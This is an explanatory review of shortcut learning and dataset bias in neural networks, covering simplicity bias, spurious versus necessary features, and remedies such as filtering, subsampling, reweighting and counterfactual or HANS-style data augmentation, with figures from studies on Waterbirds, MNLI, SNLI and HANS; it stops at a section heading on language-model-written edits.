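*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to produce a simple decision rule when the data also support a more complex one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it with images made of two halves. One half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other shows a car or a truck. In the 50,000 training images, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image.

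Four image networks all reached 100% accuracy on this task. Replacing the vehicles with random ones had no effect on their outputs, but replacing the digits with random ones reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, got 95.4% when it had to classify the vehicles alone. So it could tell cars from trucks, but it used the digit when there was one.

That experiment rules out inability as the cause, but not a shortage of conflicting examples, because its data contain none. Shah and colleagues included some in another experiment, using artificial data with one simple feature that predicts the label 95% of the time and many complex features that predict it perfectly. A network needs only one cut-off to use the simple feature. Along each complex feature, the two classes alternate in seven bands, so the network needs six cut-offs to separate them.

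Small networks trained on the complex features alone got 100% on new data. When the simple feature was also present, they ignored the complex ones and got about 95%. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they must have memorised most of the examples on which the simple feature was wrong. Changing the learning rate and other training settings didn't solve the problem. The preference for the simple feature lowered accuracy even on data just like the training data.

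Later work has confirmed the effect. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines it rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports it for a ten-class version of the two-part images. But networks don't always ignore the harder features completely. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these features can remain useful for prediction, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) cites similar evidence from networks trained on ordinary photographs.

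Simplicity is only one reason a network relies on a cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, called *availability*. In one test, each image had a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photo than the object does.

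"Too much" here means relying on a cue more than the best possible classifier would. Hermann and colleagues make this comparison because some reliance on a cue can be statistically optimal when the relevant feature predicts the label imperfectly, so a tester shouldn't always expect zero reliance.

### When does the cue win?

A shortage of conflicting examples and a preference for the cue are not entirely separate explanations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines them in one condition for a simple linear model with two features. The model favours the cue when

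β_cue (2α − 1) > β_task,

where α is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and each β is the strength of a feature's signal. At α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the cue wins if its signal is more than 1.11 times as strong as the relevant feature's. At α = 0.75 it has to be more than twice as strong, and at α = 0.5 it never wins. So how many conflicting examples are enough depends on how strong the cue is.

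The total amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A decision rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus *D* extra bits for each example because its predictions are imperfect. With *N* examples the total is *L* + *ND*, so the more complex but more accurate rule becomes cheaper when

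*N* > (*L*_complex − *L*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex).

If recognising the bird takes 3,000 more bits to describe than recognising the background, and saves half a bit per image, then it pays off above 6,000 images. (These numbers are made up.)

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a colour and a watermark, and the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. In some experiments, more data made the networks switch from using the colour to using the digit's shape. In others, more data made them switch from the shape to the watermark, which was harder to learn and predicted the label better in training, but was unreliable elsewhere. Collecting more data from the same source can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another. Real features are rarely as easy to separate as these, so the switching point would be hard to calculate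 for an ordinary dataset.

The best training procedure can depend on the cue too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained models on images of digits with an added pixel that predicted the label. When the pixel was faint, standard gradient descent learned the digits better than Muon, a newer training algorithm. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the pixel and the digits at the same time.

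### Irrelevant and necessary features

Sometimes a model is right to use a suspected cue. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that researchers call two different kinds of feature "spurious". An *irrelevant* feature, such as the director's name in a film review, has no effect on the right answer. A *necessary* feature affects the right answer but isn't enough to determine it.

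Negation can be necessary for determining the label, even though many sentences with "not" aren't contradictions. For example, if the premise says that a difference adds up to a large sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. With "not" blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be.

Joshi and colleagues define the distinction with two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
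- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

An irrelevant feature has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, while a necessary feature has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. Word overlap is a necessary feature, because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually means the premise no longer entails it.

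The two kinds of feature need different tests. For a director's name, the tester can change the name and check that the answer stays the same. Changing "not" should often change the answer, so the tester instead needs examples that share the feature but have different labels, as in HANS. Those examples will also differ in other ways, and the model may fail because of those differences.

Neither HANS scores nor MNLI scores cleanly measure how much a model relies on word overlap. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI, it got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with high word overlap. BERT-base got 12.9% and 82.5%. They suggest that HANS partly measures how well a model handles unfamiliar grammar, such as passives. The MNLI pairs may be too easy, because a negation in the premise reveals the answer for many of them.

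### Why removing a necessary feature does damage

Joshi and colleagues also tried deleting irrelevant and necessary features from RoBERTa's internal representation. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the MNLI examples, giving 90% of those the label "neutral". Their necessary feature was word overlap. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label. They then trained a simple classifier to detect each feature in the representation, deleted the direction the classifier used, and repeated this many times.

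Removing the punctuation barely changed accuracy. Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments after about 300 rounds, just when the overlap became hard to detect. The model needs to combine overlap with other information, such as who did what to whom, so deleting the overlap also destroys the combination. Masking every "not" in a training set should do similar harm.

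Balancing the data is a milder remedy because it leaves the feature in place, but it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on high-overlap pairs with equal numbers of each label, it did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. The two kinds of pairs can require different knowledge, such as knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" or that northern Canada is cold. Models trained with and without "!!" showed no such difference. So an accuracy gap that remains after balancing may mean the model needs more examples of the harder group, even if it no longer uses the shortcut.

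### Choosing a remedy

Checking the test first makes sense because it usually takes the least effort. A tester can ask whether the feature affects the right answer, have people take the test, and try a second test of the same cue. If these checks confirm the failure, the next steps are to count the conflicting examples, retrain without the cue, and try inoculation.

After applying any remedy, the tester should repeat the targeted test. Mikula and colleagues found that models trained directly on other question-answering datasets still relied on biases more than people did, so a better score on unfamiliar data doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on the bias.

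| Finding | Remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is irrelevant but predicts the label in the training data | Simplify the data by removing, masking or balancing the cue | Fairly strong for a known cue that is easy to isolate. Weak for necessary features, which should stay in the data, though balancing may still help. |
| Conflicting examples are rare, and a few more close the gap | Add conflicting examples in varied forms | Moderate. Models often improve on the kind of example added, but may learn a new cue. |
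| Conflicting examples are common, and the model learns the harder feature once the cue is gone | Regularise training, meaning change it to discourage reliance on the cue | Mixed. The preference is well established, but combining several networks or training on deliberately misleading inputs did not cure it in the data of Shah and colleagues. |
| The cue agrees with the label almost everywhere in the source | Collect different data, from other places or people | Moderate. The reasoning is sound, but much of the direct evidence comes from artificial data, and new sources can bring new cues. |
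| The model still fails after fair training without the cue | Restrict its use to cases it handles reliably, or choose another model | Strong as a precaution, provided that users can recognise the unsafe cases. It does not repair the model. |
| People fail too, or a second test of the cue disagrees | Correct the test before changing the model | Strong. The HANS and MNLI scores show how much the choice of examples can matter. |

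## Does removing or rebalancing training data help?

When a cue predicts the label in the training data, the most direct remedy is to change the data so that it no longer does. There are four common ways to do this without collecting anything new:

- *Filtering* deletes examples whose labels the cue gives away. A *bias-only model*, meaning a weak or partly blinded model such as a hypothesis-only classifier, can pick them out.
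- *Masking* hides the cue in every example, for instance by painting over the background of each photo.
- *Subsampling* deletes examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.
- *Reweighting* keeps every example but makes the rare ones count for more in training.

In Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. Subsampling would keep 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795. Reweighting would keep all the images, but each waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

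The mask itself can become a cue. Replacing every negation word in MNLI's hypotheses with a blank would make 76% of the hypotheses with a blank contradictions, so the blank would predict the label just as well as the negation did. Masking is better suited to an irrelevant cue, such as the ruler beside a skin lesion. Even then, the patch that covers the ruler should also appear at random in images without a ruler.

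### How many examples to delete

Deleting every contradiction with "no" creates a new cue, as Gururangan and colleagues warned, and its size is easy to work out for MNLI. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts in the first row below for hypotheses with a negation word:

| Training data | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
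|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11,158 (76%) | 1,992 (14%) | 1,521 (10%) |
| After deleting all these contradictions | 0 | 1,992 (57%) | 1,521 (43%) |
| After cutting each label to the smallest count | 1,521 (33%) | 1,521 (33%) | 1,521 (33%) |

In the second version, no pair with a negation word is labeled a contradiction, so negation is a stronger cue than it was in the original data. The third version almost eliminates the cue by dropping 10,108 pairs, or 5% of this training split.

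### Adversarial filtering

Cutting each label to the same count only works for a cue that somebody has already noticed. *AFLite*, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, doesn't need a suspicion about a particular cue. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
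2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier on the lists in the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out part.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with new random splits.
4. Give each example a *predictability score*, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores are above a chosen threshold.
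6. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

If an example was held out 50 times and the classifiers got it right 48 of those times, its score is 0.96, so it would probably be removed in an early round.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the result and tested it on the HANS pairs where each shortcut is wrong:

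| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88% | 28% | 22% |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 57% | 20% | 14% |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94% | 46% | 39% |

The random-subset control shows that losing two-thirds of the data does harm by itself, and that the choice of pairs more than made up for this. But the scores leave out the HANS pairs where "entailment" is correct, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment" would also have improved. On seven other groups of difficult NLI examples, the model trained on filtered data scored within 3 points of the one trained on all the data.

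Filtering did worse with photographs, where it lowered accuracy a lot, though less than deleting images at random did. On a set of unusually hard images, the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 got 20.6% right after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of it, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

AFLite also removes examples that are simply easy, a possibility Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. After stricter filtering of SNLI, including the examples used for evaluation, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and people's fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Part of RoBERTa's drop results from the filter using RoBERTa's own representations to choose which examples to keep.

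Anyone who filters data with a bias-only model also assumes that the full model will rely on the same cues. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, using MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In around a third to a half of cases, the bias-only model didn't predict the main model's behaviour. They conclude that giving less weight to all the examples a bias-only model flags wastes training data.

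### Making the groups equal

If the training data have labels for the cue as well as the task, subsampling or reweighting the groups needs no bias-only model. Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. They also tried balancing only the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, which requires no labels for the cue. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

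| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal classes, subsampled | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Equal classes, reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal groups, subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Equal groups, reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |

Balancing the groups helped on all four datasets, with gains ranging from 1 or 2 points on MNLI to about 10 on CivilComments. The small gains may be due to chance, since the MNLI score also changed by more than that when the training data barely changed. MNLI's classes were already almost the same size, so subsampling them removed only about 300 of 206,175 pairs, yet the score was 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training.

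Balancing the classes can leave the correlation between a cue and the label unchanged. Waterbirds has 3,682 images of landbirds and 1,113 of waterbirds. Cutting the landbird images to 1,113 at random would leave about 1,057 of those on land and 56 on water, so the background would still match the label in 95% of all images.

The 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got with ordinary training on Waterbirds is surprisingly high. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with the same type of network, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%. The difference is probably due to how Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings. For each method, they tried 50 combinations and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged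 over the four datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 for group subsampling, so subsampling's advantage grew from 5.3 points to 10.5. A developer who can label the groups in only a small part of the data should probably start with the validation set.

### Why throwing data away can work

Training on 224 images can be better than training on 4,795, partly because a large network can memorise the rare examples, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did. Reweighting then has little effect, because multiplying a loss of almost zero by 62 still gives almost zero.

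Idrissi and colleagues make a similar point about linear classifiers. If such a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training without regularisation moves its boundary to a position that depends only on the nearest examples, regardless of their weights. Subsampling can move the boundary by removing some of those examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a proof that equal group sizes lower the worst-group error of one such classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

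The experiments fit this account. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, group reweighting lost 12 points on average and group subsampling lost 1.5. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

MNLI is the main exception. Cutting its six groups to 1,521 pairs each keeps only 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the data, to remove a cue that occurs in 7% of the pairs. Another method, weighting the loss by group during training, reached 78.0% on MNLI. Removing only enough pairs with negated hypotheses to balance their labels would keep 95% of the data, but Idrissi and colleagues didn't test that.

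Discarding data can also leave too little for the model to learn the task. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a simulation with tissue images in which the hospital was the cue and the smaller class had only 100 images. Accuracy averaged over the groups was lowest when the two classes were the same size, rose when the larger class was moderately larger, and fell again when it was far larger.

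### Has anyone confirmed the Waterbirds result?

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% ± 1.6 for group reweighting on Waterbirds. All four of its scores for this method, and their standard deviations, match those of Idrissi and colleagues to the decimal. They are probably copied, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

*SAGE* (2026) reports 92.9% on Waterbirds for retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data, and 89.9% for weighting the loss by group. Simple subsampling scores nearly as high, at 89.1%, but the scores come from different experiments with different tuning.

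None of these ways of balancing works if a group is empty. In a version of Waterbirds where the background always agrees with the label, there are no training images of waterbirds on land to keep or to give more weight. The 2025 study of superclasses reports a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% for ordinary training on this version.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Waterbirds has one known cue, but ordinary text has thousands of words that each predict a label slightly. Serrano and colleagues tried to weaken all of them together. They gave each training example *i* a weight *q*ᵢ, and used an optimiser to find weights for which every common word was as close as possible to equally common under each label:

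Σ *q*ᵢ · 1[example *i* contains word *j* and has label *y*] / Σ *q*ᵢ · 1[example *i* contains word *j*] = 1 / (number of labels).

They did this for every word that appeared at least 100 times, which meant 3,866 words in SNLI. The table shows how far the label shares were from equal, on average. It also shows the same measure for 200 random pairs of neighbouring words, which the optimiser ignored:

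| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Quora questions | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method failed on MNLI, where the imbalance rose from 0.022 to 0.084. On the other three datasets, the method made single words less predictive but word pairs more predictive.

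Serrano and colleagues then trained new RoBERTa-large models on the reweighted data and repeated their permutation test, which checks whether a model's errors are concentrated on examples whose labels are unusual for the words they contain. For SNLI, the *p*-values rose from between 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻²³ to about 10⁻¹⁴, which is still very strong evidence of bias. For the Quora questions, the largest *p*-value was 0.000012. Only the QNLI models no longer showed clear evidence of bias, with *p*-values from 0.26 to 0.76, and their bias was already weak before the reweighting. Validation accuracy changed by only about a point.

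The *p*-values don't measure how much bias was left. The remaining bias could not have come only from RoBERTa's pretraining, because small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets.

There are several possible explanations. The models may have learned pairs of words instead of individual words. Some examples with unusual labels may be of poor quality. Reweighting also can't add variety. To balance the word "nobody" in SNLI, each of the 13 sentence pairs that contain it but aren't contradictions would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction with the word, and the model would still train on only 13 different examples of this kind.

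Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. That seems right when the data contains thousands of overlapping cues, but it is a weaker argument against balancing one known cue, which is much easier.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Serrano and colleagues aimed for equal label shares because *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label. With two labels, the condition is *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every word *x*ᵢ. For example, the word "amazing" may be common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in negative or sarcastic ones, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

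Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how datasets come to violate this condition. Suppose a writer thinks of examples from an unbiased source, but rejects each negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r*. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with "amazing" is then 1 / (2 − *r*). If the writer rejects a third of the negative ones, the share is 60%. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't change this share.

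To detect such a bias, they calculate a *z-statistic*:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of examples with the word, *p̂* is the share of them with the label in question, and *p*₀ is the share one would expect without bias. If a word occurs in 400 examples and 240 are positive, then *p̂* = 0.6, *p*₀ = 0.5 and

*z* = 0.1 / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4.

If the tester chose the word beforehand, this is strong evidence, since chance alone would produce a *z* of 4 or more about once in 32,000 tries. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing them all would turn up roughly one such word by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which raises the threshold to about 5.

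The same 60% share would give a *z* of only 1.3 in 40 examples, but a *z* of 40 in 40,000 examples. A high *z* therefore doesn't mean that a word is a strong cue. In SNLI, the two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are very common and only slightly skewed.

Small skews still seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it one-word inputs. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect within real sentences may differ.

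Their analysis also gives some support to filtering. They looked at the SNLI examples on which a model's confidence had varied most during training, which earlier researchers had found to be good training data. In these examples, far fewer words had a significant *z* than in a random sample of the same size.

### What complete balancing would throw away

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing everything would be too much. They give a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

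| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the data meet the condition for single words. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and would then probably call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too, by adding each phrase again with the opposite label, would leave nothing to learn. The results of Serrano and colleagues suggest that the problem with word pairs also arises in real data.

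Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When people lack context, they rely on defaults, such as the assumption that somebody who gets a present is happy. A model trained on data without such correlations couldn't learn these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see good reason to stop a model from having a default.

Instead of more balancing, they suggest training on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, relying less on large task-specific training sets, and letting models decline to answer. To show why a model should be able to decline, they gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't say whether the writer liked the film, but the classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

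Much of this dispute is about what the data is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" as a cue is sensible if the aim is only to sort real film reviews accurately, but object when the aim is to build or test a model that understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some harmful correlations. Neither side gives a reason to leave an irrelevant cue in the data, such as a black frame around a skin lesion.

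### Amplifying the bias to test a model

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) worry that balanced data hide the remaining biases and make it harder to tell whether a model can resist them. They propose evaluating models and training methods using training sets with *more* bias. They don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose or using these sets to train a model that people will rely on.

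In one version of their method, a program clusters similar examples and finds the most common label in each cluster. Examples that have their cluster's most common label count as bias-aligned, and the rest count as bias-conflicting. The researchers train a model on only the aligned examples and test it on conflicting ones from the original evaluation data.

For MNLI, this kept 79% of the training pairs. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell by only about 2 points on the ordinary evaluation data, from 90.4%, but it fell from 71.9% to 50.5% on the conflicting examples and from 56.5% to 2.9% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts are wrong. Deleting a random 21% of the training pairs instead had almost no effect on either.

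Cleaning data by deleting examples whose labels differ from those of similar examples may remove some labelling mistakes, but it could also remove much of what keeps a model from using a shortcut.

Reif and Schwartz then applied two remedies to the amplified MNLI data. Giving less weight to examples that were easy for a bias-only model raised accuracy on the conflicting examples from 50.5% to 50.7%. Keeping only the one-third of examples on which a model's confidence varied most raised it to 51.4%. Both remedies work by shifting training toward the conflicting examples, but almost none were left. Restoring 20% of the removed conflicting examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Further additions helped more slowly, and even with 70% restored, the model was still less accurate than the one trained on the full data.

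## Does adding training examples help?

*Data augmentation* adds new examples to the training set, which can provide variety that deleting or reweighting existing examples can't. To counter a dataset bias, the new examples have to make the cue less predictive of the label, either by pairing the cue with other labels or by making it equally common under every label.

### Adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI

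MNLI has very few pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, their challenge set, without reusing any HANS pairs. This enlarged the training set by about 8%. Half of the new pairs were entailments, so the accuracy of the rule "full overlap means entailment" fell from 89% to 53%.

They then retrained their four models. The last three columns give accuracy on the HANS pairs where each shortcut is wrong:

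| Model | MNLI, before | MNLI, after | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% | 26% | 74% | 100% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four also got at least 92% right where the shortcuts give the correct answer, so they hadn't just switched to answering "non-entailment".

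DA ignores word order, so it treats many of the new pairs as identical even though their labels differ. That explains its 26%, and probably some of its loss on MNLI. BERT's gain of 0.3 points on MNLI may be due to chance, since scores varied by more than that among the 100 BERT models trained on the same data.

### Sentence types left out of training

BERT may have scored perfectly because it had memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 sentence types out of the added data and tested the model on those six.

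Adding training pairs raised BERT's average accuracy from 12% to 56% on the 15 types where the shortcut is wrong, but lowered it from 98% to 73% on the 15 types where the shortcut is right. Over all 30 types, the average rose only from 55% to 64%.

The averages hide large differences between types. In each row below, the researchers left out both versions of the construction together:

| Construction left out | Shortcut right, before → after | Shortcut wrong, before → after |
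|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "by the actor" (lexical overlap) | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Adverb, "certainly" or "probably" | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause after a verb, "remembered that" or "said that" | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |

BERT usually recognized that "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned and that "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not, even though the added data included neither type. In the last row, BERT scored well in the final column, but it also rejected nearly all the "because" sentences, where the clause does follow, so it had apparently learned to reject the whole construction.

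Added examples can contain a bias of their own and teach the model a new shortcut, as passives show most clearly. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT trained on plain MNLI got every such pair right. When McCoy and colleagues added training examples that included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT got 0% of these pairs right. They suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

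### A few hundred swapped sentences

Adding 30,000 template sentences is an imprecise way to find out why BERT failed. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to test whether BERT lacked the relevant grammar or had too little training that required it. If pretraining had already taught BERT the grammar, a few examples of one construction should help with others too; otherwise, BERT would need many examples of every construction.

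Their best method takes a hypothesis sentence from MNLI and swaps its subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes the premise, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" becomes the hypothesis, and the label is neutral. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount of added data. The table gives average accuracy:

| Test pairs | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
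|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 30% | 44% | 64% | 66% |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

The 405 added pairs are only about 0.1% of MNLI, yet they also helped with constructions they didn't contain. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on sentences with relative clauses ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") rose from 33% to 83%. This suggests that BERT already had the grammar for those constructions. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with scrambled word order and random labels, which didn't help. The improvement therefore required grammatical examples, not just evidence that word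 overlap can be uninformative.

Passives were again an exception, with accuracy on the non-entailed ones rising only from 1% to 13%. BERT may therefore lack what it needs to handle them, or may need many more examples. Accuracy stayed at 1% even when the added examples were 1,215 pairs made by turning sentences into passives.

The overall HANS score rose by only 5 or 6 points because BERT lost accuracy where the shortcut is right. Every swapped pair has the same label, so some of the gain probably comes from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. The results from a mixed set of 405 swapped and passive pairs, which included entailments, fit this explanation. Accuracy on lexical overlap pairs rose to 64% where the shortcut is wrong and stayed at 92% where it is right. The overall score was 65%, slightly better than with swaps alone. A developer who adds conflicting examples should usually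 add similar ones that keep the original label.

### Editing a text to change its label

Swapping words by rule works only for simple sentences. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit training examples instead. They told workers to change the label, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. A worker might make a negative film review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Training on the originals together with their edited versions is called *counterfactual data augmentation*.

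The method weakens cues without anyone having to identify them first. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. A worker who reverses the verdict in a review of a horror film has no reason to change the film's genre, so "horror" appears in both versions of the review, once with each label. The same applies to every other word the workers leave unchanged.

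Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions with 3,400 original reviews, so both training sets were the same size:

| Test data | BERT, originals | BERT, with edits | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% | 59.6% | 92.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% | 65.9% | 82.7% |
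| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% | 55.3% | 68.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

The Bi-LSTM is a smaller network without BERT's pretraining, and it gained much more from the edits. The results from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp matter most, because nobody had edited those texts. Training with edits gave the better score in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and these three sources. The gains on edited film reviews are less informative, since a BERT classifier could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from learning the editors' style.

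They also collected edits for about 1,700 SNLI pairs. Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, which gave four new pairs per original. Other workers then checked the labels, and about 9% of the data failed the checks. The table shows BERT's accuracy after three kinds of training:

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
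|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 including edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits helped most when only the premise changed. They also made the label much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier got 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the mixed set. However, accuracy on original pairs fell by 4 points, and training on the full SNLI set still gave better results on two of the three tests.

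Edited reviews cost more than ordinary ones. Workers spent about five minutes editing each review, and the project cost $10,778. Labelling an existing review is much quicker, so a developer could have bought far more ordinary examples with the same budget. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 93.2% on the original test set and 88.3% on the edited one. Adding the 1,700 edited reviews raised the score on the edited set to 93.9% and left the score on the original set unchanged, so the two kinds of data can complement each other.

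### What the edits leave out

Edited data often help less than expected. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He argue that this is because the edits cover only a few of the features that determine the label, so a model may fail to learn the others.

The same mechanism that neutralises "horror" can cause this. Suppose an editor turns a bad review into a good one by changing "awful" to "great", but leaves in "the plot is predictable", which is a real reason to dislike a film. That criticism now appears equally often with both labels, so training reduces the model's reliance on it, as it does for any feature the editor leaves unchanged, relevant or not.

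The reviews collected by Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a single edit of each text misses many features. Two workers edited each review independently, and on average both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. Only one of the two versions went into the dataset. Collecting several edits of each text would cover more features but cost more.

### Having language models write the edits

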